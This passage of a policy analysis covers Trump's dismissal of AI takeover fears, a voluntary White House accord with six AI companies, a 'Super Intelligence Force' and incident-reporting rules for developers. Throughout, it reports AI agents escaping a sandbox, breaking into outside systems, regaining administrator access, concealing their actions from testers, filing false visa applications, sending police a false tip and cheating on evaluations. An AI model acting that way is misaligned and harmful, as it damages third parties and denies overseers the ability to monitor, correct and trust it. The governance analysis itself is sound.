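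To support his case, Trump claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" a hands-off policy on AI. Stan pointed out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced it. China's public statements that week were mixed. On Monday Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised the calls for a slowdown and complained of "fear-mongering". That fits Trump's belief that China would not slow down, but fits badly with his belief that China was pleased.

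A day earlier, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had warned in an article that AI endangered the country's national security. He singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber for their hacking abilities, RTL Today reported. China therefore had some reason to negotiate over such models, and Xi was due at the White House the following week. This gave Altman's hope for international coordination some basis, though a shared fear would not by itself produce an agreement that either country could verify.

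Much also depends on how large the American lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up. Trump insisted that the United States was ahead. A country that is well ahead can be somewhat cautious and stay ahead, and Amodei expected progress under his plan to "still seem fast". If the lead is only a few months, Trump has the stronger argument.

Either way, it is an argument against slowing down. It gives little reason to oppose measures that wouldn't slow development, such as requiring developers to tell a company promptly when their agents have broken into its systems. Trump could keep his whole position on China and still accept the kind of reporting his task force discussed in November.

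### Earlier "hoaxes"

Trump called the fear of AI "even wilder than" both the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia and "the Global Warming Scam". In the post about industry leaders, he added Ukraine and his two impeachments to the list. According to ABC News, he later suggested that the people calling for AI guardrails had also warned about climate change.

Trump's argument relies on the idea that people should pay less attention to a source that has raised false alarms before. That is sensible, but it applies here only if the earlier alarms were false and the same people raised them. The comparison with climate change works against him, because he dismissed that danger and scientists have confirmed it with strong evidence. The Russia investigation and the impeachments were disputes about his own conduct, so they have no bearing on what a swarm of AI agents can do to a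 server.

The alarm in September also came from different people, the chief executives of AI companies. One of them, Altman, had met Trump the week before on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas.

"Hoax" is also a stronger charge than Trump needed. A hoax requires somebody to be lying, but Amodei could have been sincere and badly wrong. Four days later, the technology podcaster Andrew Sharp took a more defensible position in *Some of All Fears* (2026), calling anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". Someone who agrees with Sharp can doubt the 6-to-12-month forecast, or think the press made too much of the OpenAI attack, without explaining why rival executives would all join in one deception.

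### A strong president as the only guardrail

Fourth, Trump argued that AI needed no control except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He pointed to the "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" the government already had over AI companies.

The boast has some substance. A president can act within days, while Congress may take years to pass a law. In June, Amodei himself complained that policy, especially legislation, "moves very slowly", and called the machinery for making it "slow and rickety". If a dangerous model appeared next month, a White House order might be the only way to stop its release in time. The suspension of Anthropic's model had shown that the administration could do this.

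But even a strong president can only act on attacks he has been told about, and developers took months to reveal most of those that agents carried out in 2026. Researchers did not tell the Department of Education about the agents on its website until eleven days after Trump posted.

The powers he described are also less complete than he suggested. Criminal law is poorly suited to rogue agents, and his June order did not set up mandatory licensing. If the safeguard is Trump himself, it also lasts only until his term ends in January 2029.

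### The claim to have stopped Anthropic

As proof that his guardrail worked, Trump wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things.'" He gave the example of Amodei, who he said was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel.'" Scribner reported that Trump did not elaborate on what he had stopped, and that the White House did not immediately answer when Axios asked.

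Trump could have meant any of several episodes. Scribner recalled that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the military considers a danger to its security, and that the administration had stalled the release of Claude Mythos. Trump may also have meant the suspended model, in which case he was taking credit for protecting the country from an AI that was too good at hacking.

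That seems to conflict with the word "hoax", because if AI poses no danger, there was nothing to stop. But Trump wrote that he had stopped "people", so the two claims can be consistent. On this reading, the hoax is the idea of a machine acting by itself, while AI is a tool, the danger comes from the executives who control it, and a firm president can keep them in line.

This is probably the most coherent account of what Trump believed that day. It would allow him to worry about AI-powered cyberattacks that a person had ordered, but it doesn't account for rogue agents. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and disciplining Altman beforehand would have helped only if it had made his staff watch the agents more closely. By September, detailed evidence of rogue agents was public, and Trump did not address it in his argument.

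### Sacks's "psyop" and the response in Washington

David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who had been Trump's AI "czar" and still advised him, had described AI alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In the week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", a campaign to manipulate what people believe. They linked it to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, Basu reported.

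The motives they named are real enough. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models, and free models that anyone can download take business from them. A scare about powerful AI could lead to rules that makers of free models would struggle to meet. The midterm elections, in which data centres had become an issue, were less than two months away.

But a motive does not show that anyone coordinated, and the sources of the best evidence of danger do not fit this theory. Hugging Face, which depends on open models more than almost any other company, was the first to report the July attack, and OpenAI then confirmed facts that embarrassed it. Big developers trying to discredit open-source AI would probably not have started by showing that their own agents were breaking into other people's computers.

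Trump similarly treated separate groups as one when he described a "SICK conspiracy" against both AI and data centres. Residents who oppose a data centre near their homes have different complaints from executives who want to pace AI development, and Anthropic needs data centres to train its models.

Sacks made a better point when he replied to Amodei and Altman that the two of them could control AI's pace without any regulatory framework, since they ran the companies and nobody was forcing them to train larger models. But if only one slowed down, his company would fall behind the other's, and if both did, they would fall behind any developer that refused to join. Outside evaluators may help by letting one company check whether another is keeping an agreement to slow down, though they can do little about a company that never made one.

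Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, Stan reported. Democrats, whom Trump had accused of stoking the panic, called on Congress to act. Congress appeared deadlocked on AI, so any quick response would have to come from the companies or from Trump.

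## The executive order, the company accord and the task force

On 19 September, five days after he called an AI takeover a hoax, Trump announced an "AI Force" and an AI czar, an official who coordinates AI policy across agencies. David Sacks had held that title earlier in Trump's term. Over the next four weeks, the AI Force got a new name, four leaders, a charter and a deadline. In that time, Trump also signed an executive order, and he and leaders of six companies signed an agreement on how to control the companies' models.

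The announcement is weak evidence that Trump had changed his mind about the danger, because a president who thought AI was harmless might still want a group to promote it. When he named the group's leaders on 4 October, he first mentioned making sure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and then protecting Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That statement is consistent with his "hoax" posts. The documents that he and his officials wrote are better evidence of his views.

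### An order that changed a name

Under the White House's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Mills's *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434.

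Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc noted that the order cites no other consultation.

The legal definition stayed the same. US law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set, so the government's official term, "super intelligence", also covers spam filters.

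An executive order binds the agencies that answer to the president. It cannot change statutes, so existing laws still refer to "artificial intelligence". Trump also exempted old rules, contracts and grants, and the rest of the order applies only as far as the law allows. Companies, states and courts can keep writing "AI". A later president could cancel the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

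Trump called on Congress to write the name into law so that it would last (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence'* reported that Trump issued a separate order on America.gov, a website meant to bring the main public services together. The renaming order does not require anyone to test a model or report an attack, so the breaches of government websites that came to light that month are a poor explanation for it. They may help explain the agreement the companies signed the same day.

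The new name is also an odd choice for someone who had just called takeover risk a hoax. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, which is the kind of machine that people who worry about takeover have in mind. Trump plainly meant the word as praise, but he has made official documents harder to understand, because a "super intelligence incident" could now involve anything from a faulty chatbot to a swarm of agents.

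### What the six companies promised

Trump and the company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch for technology executives. The lunch began behind closed doors and ended on the White House driveway, where Trump took questions for about half an hour with the executives lined up behind him. "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," he said, according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

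This constitution fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. Besides Trump, the signatories were:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, still widely known as xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Amodei's name is surprising because Trump had publicly attacked him two weeks earlier. Sam Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Stan (2026) reported in *'This is a start'* that Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the White House but did not sign. She also cited reports that Zuckerberg had pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted the text himself. If so, one of the companies the accord covers wrote it in a hurry.

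Models from three of the six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had recently got into outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a fourth, Meta, had disclosed a recent test in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

The accord sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, followed the accord's text closely.

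| Layer | What each company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Make sure the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways" | Which tests to run, and what result should stop a release |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems | How far the team is independent of the people who build the models |
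| Outside auditor or evaluator | Work with an independent body that assesses whether the controls work | What the evaluator may see, and whether it may publish |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that someone fixes the problems | Whether the directors must tell anyone outside the company |

ANI wrote that the document "mandates" these layers, which is too strong. Mascellino wrote that companies "should" establish them, and Reuters used verbs such as "urges" and "asks". The signatories were firmer at the end of the document, where they wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law ever requires it. They also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

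The phrase about hacking "in unintended ways" matters most for judging Trump's position because it comes close to defining a rogue agent. So does "alignment", safety researchers' term for whether a model does what its developers intend. Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed a document that treats rogue agents as a real problem.

The accord is easier to reconcile with the word "hoax" than with another claim Trump made on 14 September. It contains no promises about an AI takeover, so he could sign it and still think the idea ridiculous. But he had also written that the country needed no guardrail except a strong president, and the accord endorsed four more, all inside the companies. It is unclear how much his signature shows about his own views, since Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the text, while Trump's posts read like his own.

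The accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models, so Amodei did not get the slowdown he had asked for. He told reporters the accord was only "a start", Basu reported.

### Reporting, testing and enforcement

None of the four promises requires a company to tell an outsider about an incident. The technical staff and the auditors report to the board. OpenAI could have kept all four promises and still taken almost three months to inform the Australian government, and Google could have kept them without publishing anything about the three websites that Gemini entered. The accord therefore did not address companies' failure to disclose incidents, which the public had most reason to complain about that month.

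It does slightly better on testing. The first layer implies some tests, since a company can hardly monitor what its models can do without testing them. But the companies choose the tests, and no result obliges them to hold a model back. The government gets no access either, and still had to rely on the voluntary scheme in Trump's June order for that.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of what the layers might achieve. The first layer would have added little, because OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the agents in June and staff let the test continue. The second layer, a separate team checking the response, might have asked harder questions.

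The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will dismiss safety warnings. Basu noted that during Altman's keynote on 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who hear from safety staff directly could overrule such executives, if they were willing to.

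The main outside check on compliance is the auditor, whom the company itself brings in. The accord calls for an assessment but gives the evaluator no right to publish it. Amodei and Altman had promised evaluators broader access on 12 September, and Amodei's offer included the freedom to report incidents independently.

The agreement sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Mascellino concluded that it "creates no new regulatory requirements".

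The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, may still offer one legal route. It can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might treat a company that claimed to have the four layers but never built them the same way. The case would be hard to bring, because the word "should" is vague and the commission would have to show that the claim misled somebody. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, became one of the task force's leaders five days after the signing, so the companies have some reason to take their promise seriously.

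### The case for voluntary agreements, and against

At the White House that day, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

The administration has a fair case on speed. The companies signed 17 days after Amodei published his essay, while Congress appeared deadlocked. A law would have taken much longer and might have addressed the wrong problem. Few lawmakers in January 2026 would have thought to write a rule about agents that leave notes for one another on an internal service. Companies that meet regularly can respond to a surprise like that within weeks. The accord leaves room for Congress to copy the measures later if they work.

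A better argument against penalties, which neither Vance nor Sacks is reported to have made, is that they can discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic looked for bad behaviour by its own models and published what it found. A company that expected a fine for each discovery might search less carefully, and then nobody would learn of any attack it missed.

Critics doubt that a moral promise can hold a company to anything. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" *Newsweek*'s commentary called morality something that AI cannot conceive of, and perhaps the last word people would associate with American boardrooms, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The real objection is the one about boardrooms, since the accord binds executives and not their models. A company can most easily break a promise with no penalty when keeping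 it would hurt the company most, for instance when a safety check would delay a product while a rival is about to launch its own.

The record of earlier promises supports the critics. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, gave Joe Biden voluntary commitments to test their models before release and to share information about managing AI risks with governments. Despite those commitments, OpenAI kept a breach from the Australian government three years later. Microsoft and Amazon also made the 2023 commitments but did not sign with Trump.

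Trump's own objection about China also applies to his accord, since no Chinese developer signed it. The objection has less force here because auditors and board committees are cheap. A rival that does without them saves some money and staff time but does not gain much of a lead.

Voluntary promises probably work best where a failure hurts the company itself. OpenAI's agents took over parts of its own research systems, which gives the company reason enough to want good monitoring. The accord does not address warning victims outside the company. Voluntary promises are weakest there, because a prompt warning helps the victim but brings the developer bad publicity.

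Trump may have sensed that moral force would not be enough. On the driveway, he said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, Reuters reported. The task force he announced that weekend may have grown out of that idea, although its job is to advise rather than police.

### The task force's leaders and powers

Trump named four officials on Sunday 4 October to run the "Super Intelligence Force", as the AI Force was now called:

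- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is a vice chair
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which is in effect the federal government's human resources department.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the wider membership. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the defence secretary and Sacks. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and critical infrastructure providers.

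The choice of leaders suggests a focus on security. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Michael works on military technology. The commerce secretary would have been a more natural leader for a group meant mainly to promote AI to business. But the task force also includes Sacks, who had suggested that the latest warnings were a "psyop". The cybersecurity agency had no seat.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority, and contrasted it with Europe, which had ratified a treaty in May. Congress did not create the task force and gave it no power to write rules, fine companies or demand documents, so it can only study, advise and make requests.

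Its members do have powers in their other jobs, however. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company. Michael's department decides which AI models the armed forces buy, and it had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A developer that ignored the task force would break no rule, but it would annoy several officials who could use these powers against it. This kind of pressure can work quickly, but it is less fair than a published rule because a company cannot tell in advance what will prompt it and cannot challenge a hint in court.

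Under its charter, the task force is also to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle about the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. The task force could still recommend some regulation. A member who wanted to require developers to report break-ins could argue that the duty is too light to count as overregulation. But that member would have to make the case soon after the president had praised "tremendous self-policing".

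Ruberry wrote that the task force's main product is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The task force has 120 days to produce it. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the 120 days began when the task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October would make it due on 1 February.

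That is a short time for such a large question, but long enough for several more incidents. Anthropic's three cases from the spring and the attack on Hugging Face all became known within about two weeks in July.

### The meeting of 15 October

The morning after the first official meeting, Clayton told CNBC that it had been "very good" and had built on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the members adopted the charter and divided up the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord, the first sign that anyone in government would follow up on the companies' promises. Michael took on a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

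The accord left out incident reporting, but within about two weeks the task force had started to work on it. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Bloomberg, which relied on the White House's account. At this stage, joining Michael's system was voluntary for developers.

The leaders' tone that week was much harsher than the accord's. They warned "all SI companies" that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan said the group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The visa form appears to be the "sensitive form" that Anthropic had mentioned on 9 October.

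Anthropic had rated the cases it disclosed that day as much less serious than its earlier ones, and it had told the White House about them itself. The task force still chose to make an example of the case. A mild incident that a company has reported is a poor target for a threat, because other developers may conclude that staying silent is safer. But a false visa application is made to the government itself, and the officials who handle it are unlikely to consider it mild.

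This warning is the clearest change of tone since the "hoax" posts. On 14 September Trump said nothing about agents that act without orders. A month later, the officials he had chosen scolded companies over that behaviour, before the November meeting that IBTimes UK presented as the contradiction.

### A study of "model control"

The task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel that advises the White House. The council will evaluate the risks of AI in three areas, Gold reported:

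- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning technology that can do both good and harm, such as a model that helps design vaccines but could also help design a pathogen
- "model control and accountability".

Cybersecurity and biosecurity fit Trump's written statement in September that he had stopped "people" from doing bad things with AI. A thief can use a model to break into a power company, and a terrorist can use one to plan an epidemic, but in both cases the model obeys its user. Control becomes a problem only when a model might act against the wishes of the people running it.

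That description fits both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and a takeover, which would be a loss of control on the largest scale. A study of the smaller problem has no obvious stopping point before it reaches the larger one. A month after Trump called the fear of a takeover a hoax, his task force had asked for scientific advice on a subject that includes takeovers.

This is less of a reversal than it may seem. People study how to control aircraft without expecting them to rebel, and Trump had already asked for "controllable" AI in his June memorandum. The administration's interest in control therefore predates the hoax claim, and the study is not evidence that anything changed in September. It does show that the claim did not stop Trump's own advisers from studying the subject.

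The word "accountability" could also turn the study toward whether the developer, the testing firm or the customer should be held responsible when an agent breaks into an insurer's computers. The council could spend its whole report on that question without examining how likely a model is to escape. Such a report would suit Trump, who had blamed the executives and not their machines. It would also match the leaders' warning, since notification, corrective action and taking responsibility are all things companies do.

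The council's choice of cases will show whether it is only assigning blame or also asking what more capable models could do. It could examine how agents at OpenAI regained administrator access on 19 July, or how Mythos 5 concealed what it had done in the British test. Knowing whom to blame for these events does not settle whether a more capable model could do the same on a larger scale. If the council concludes that one could, the White House will have commissioned a report that contradicts the president's posts. Trump could fully accept a report that dealt only with blame and still call a takeover a hoax.

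## The 12 November meeting and reporting by AI developers

On Thursday 12 November, members of the task force discussed how the government could get AI developers and critical industries to report incidents and attacks. The public knows about the meeting from a statement that a Trump administration spokesperson gave to a news agency, summarised in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). It covered two topics:

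- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had taken charge of the early-warning system in October, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity.
- Members discussed options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers to come forward with details of vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

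Reuters did not describe the draft standards or say whether they would be binding. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stressed that the members had discussed possible approaches and had not adopted a rule. It added that they had set up three subcommittees at the October meeting, including one for incident reporting and response.

### From "AI-powered cyberattacks" to "rogue agents"

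Within two days, journalists were describing the meeting in much more dramatic terms.

| Writer | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, summarising the statement | 13 November | "AI-powered cyberattacks" |
| Reuters, giving its own background | 13 November | "AI agents carrying out hacks without human authorisation" |
| Ana Maria Constantin, The Next Web | 13 November | "the hacks that AI agents carry out themselves" |
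| IBTimes UK | 14 November | "Rogue Agents Attacking Without Orders" |

Reuters attributed the phrase "AI-powered cyberattacks" to the spokesperson without quotation marks, so even that may be a paraphrase. To explain why the meeting mattered, Reuters added in its own words that the administration faced mounting pressure over unauthorised hacking by AI agents, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

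Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, cited the Reuters story but wrote that the task force "is responding to" AI agents that attack without a human telling them to, presenting the background to the meeting as its purpose. A day later, IBTimes UK stated as fact that Trump's advisers had "discussed attacks by autonomous AI agents". It also confused the two topics by describing "possible reporting standards for critical industries". The standards were for developers, and the members had talked only of encouraging critical industries to report.

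The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the task force examined rogue agents on 12 November. A thief may carry out an AI-powered cyberattack using an agent that does exactly as it is told. But the members probably discussed rogue agents when they turned to reporting by developers. Attacks by rogue agents were the incidents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer and autumn, and it would be very odd for a standard for reporting "safety incidents" to leave them out.

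The discussion about banks and power companies is harder to interpret. A company often can't tell whether anyone ordered an attack on it, as Hugging Face found in July.

### The demand of 9 October

IBTimes UK could have made its case better by citing Anthropic's 8 October report to the State Department. Anthropic said that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

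The task force's leaders responded the next day with a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full. They wrote that "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional."

These models did things that Anthropic had not intended, so the task force had confronted rogue agents by early October, though its leaders did not use the word "rogue" in the statement. Gold (2026) used the word in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describing an order to report and fix "rogue behavior". IBTimes UK was right that Trump's advisers had taken up the problem, but the meeting it cited provides little evidence of that.

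Curi and colleagues pointed out that the leaders had not explained how they would enforce their demand or what the penalties would be. The leaders told companies to "honor their obligations", but the company accord contains no promise to report incidents to the government. Six days later, the task force assigned Michael to build a voluntary reporting system for developers.

The leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they set no deadline. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and took roughly one to two weeks to tell the government. Without a deadline, neither Anthropic nor anyone else can tell whether that was a delay or a reasonable time to investigate.

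### What counts as an incident

Michael's standards would first need to define a reportable incident. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the definition's four categories apply only after actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

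The fourth category requires no injury. The model must deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that a government hardly needs a report to learn of a disaster that has killed 50 people. They also think the fourth category puts the steps in the wrong order, because a company often cannot know whether its model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, until it has investigated, and officials want reports partly so that they can find out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety measures. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally,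 which are often more capable than its products and may run with fewer safeguards.

A broad definition could leave officials with too many trivial reports. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and few of those attempts warrant a report to the government. Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports short and let companies send the less urgent ones in periodic batches.

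A simpler rule would require developers to report promptly whenever an agent gets into a computer outside the company without permission. That would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face, the Australian health portal and the three companies whose websites Gemini entered, but not a model that only cheats inside its sandbox. It would also miss the events of 4 and 5 July, when agents took over one of OpenAI's internal services. Those events were one of the best warnings of what was coming, so a good standard would need to collect reports of near misses too.

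### Who finds out, and how quickly

A developer can report an incident to the government, the victim or the public. Victims need the information to change their passwords, officials to look for the same attack elsewhere, and outside experts to check the company's account. In October the task force's leaders told Anthropic they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Their request about who should be told went further than the state laws, under which incident reports go to a state agency.

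OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had also told federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber director's office had replied when the story appeared.

The rules also differ in how much time they allow.

| | California | New York | European Union | Task force's October demand |
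|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Issued 9 October 2026 |
| Who receives the report | State Office of Emergency Services | State Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The task force, the victims and the public |
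| First report due | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | "Immediately" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None stated |

The European deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The shortest deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. After that, the company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's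 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports have to cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The American state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

The main problem with short deadlines is that the people who understand an incident best are busy stopping it, and reporting in stages is a sensible answer. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for urgent cases, with a simple notice first and the details once the danger has passed.

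It is harder to decide how much to publish, because a detailed account can expose trade secrets or show criminals a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. California will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. That protects companies, but outsiders would have learned almost nothing about the Hugging Face incident from one. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, researchers, including employees of OpenAI and its rivals, publicly asked how hard the sandbox had been to escape and whether there had been earlier warnings, and it turned out that there had been several.

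### What happens if nobody reports

A penalty can discourage companies from looking for problems and tempt them to hide the ones they find. Laseter warned in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Darden School of Business, 2026) that the worst outcome would be companies concealing vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. Even without a fine, companies that volunteer information face more public scrutiny than those that stay silent.

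Chris Parker, a professor at the school, suggested product recalls as a model. Like AI developers, manufacturers sometimes discover defects that neither customers nor regulators can see. American carmakers must tell the federal safety regulator within five working days of deciding that a car has a safety defect, and the regulator can fine them for being late. A similar rule for AI could punish a developer for staying silent about a rogue agent without automatically punishing it for having had one.

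Companies could still fail to look for problems, a concern that Arnold and Llerena raise about risk assessments. If a company has to report only what its assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum standard for them, it is better off doing them badly or skipping them. Arnold and Llerena would add minimum requirements and give officials the power to investigate. The task force can do neither, because it has no legal powers of its own.

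### Would anyone have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

These rules would have applied to OpenAI, as the developer. Hugging Face was the victim, and its obligations come under different laws.

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the state definition arguably did not cover the attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the four categories. Under the fourth, the agents may have deceived OpenAI, though they may only have been using every available means to finish their task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was the requirement that the attack show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

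OpenAI's later technical report somewhat strengthens the case for coverage, because the agents had repeatedly gained control of OpenAI's own systems. It still does not establish whether the agents meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose all the rules had been in force and had covered the attack. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, which gives these deadlines for a first report:

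- New York: 23 July
- European Union: 25 July, if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach
- California: 4 August.

OpenAI went public with the news on 21 July, before all three. A legal duty that began on 20 July would not have made the news public sooner, but it would have guaranteed that some official received a report.

The deadlines look more useful if they run from an earlier incident. OpenAI discovered the hijacking of an internal service on 5 July. If that had counted as an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day agents got onto the public internet and three days before the main attack. A regulator's questions might have led OpenAI to read the notes the agents had been leaving one another. Under California's 15-day limit, a report could have arrived as late as 20 July, by which time the attack was over.

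harmoniousdiscourse, in *The Courtesy Regime*, argued that no state law, federal order or European regulation had required either company to say a word. This is more convincing for the United States than for Europe. The EU's reporting duty already applied in July to developers selling their most powerful models there, even though the European Commission could not yet fine them. OpenAI could have argued that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. That argument works for the research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, but less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

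The breach of the Australian health portal is a better test of whether a law could help, because OpenAI knew about it for months and said nothing. The state definition probably would not have covered that breach either, because nobody was injured, so American law probably would not have applied to the delay that a foreign prime minister had most reason to complain about.

### The federal challenge to state laws

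Trump opposes even these limited state duties. In his December 2025 order on a national AI policy, he set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, separate from the task force that met in November, to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for legislation to override state rules that conflicted with his policy. The Week's *AI* reports that he "even threatened to sue states" that passed and enforced their own AI rules.

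The reporting duties in California and New York stay in force unless a court or Congress cancels them. The administration's argument for a single national rule has some merit, since a company dealing with a fast-moving attack should not have to fill in a different form for every state. But if the state laws were cancelled before a binding federal standard replaced them, no American law written for AI incidents would require developers to report such incidents.

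California's law allows the state to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. If Michael wrote such a standard and the state accepted it, developers could follow it instead of California's rule without anyone going to court.

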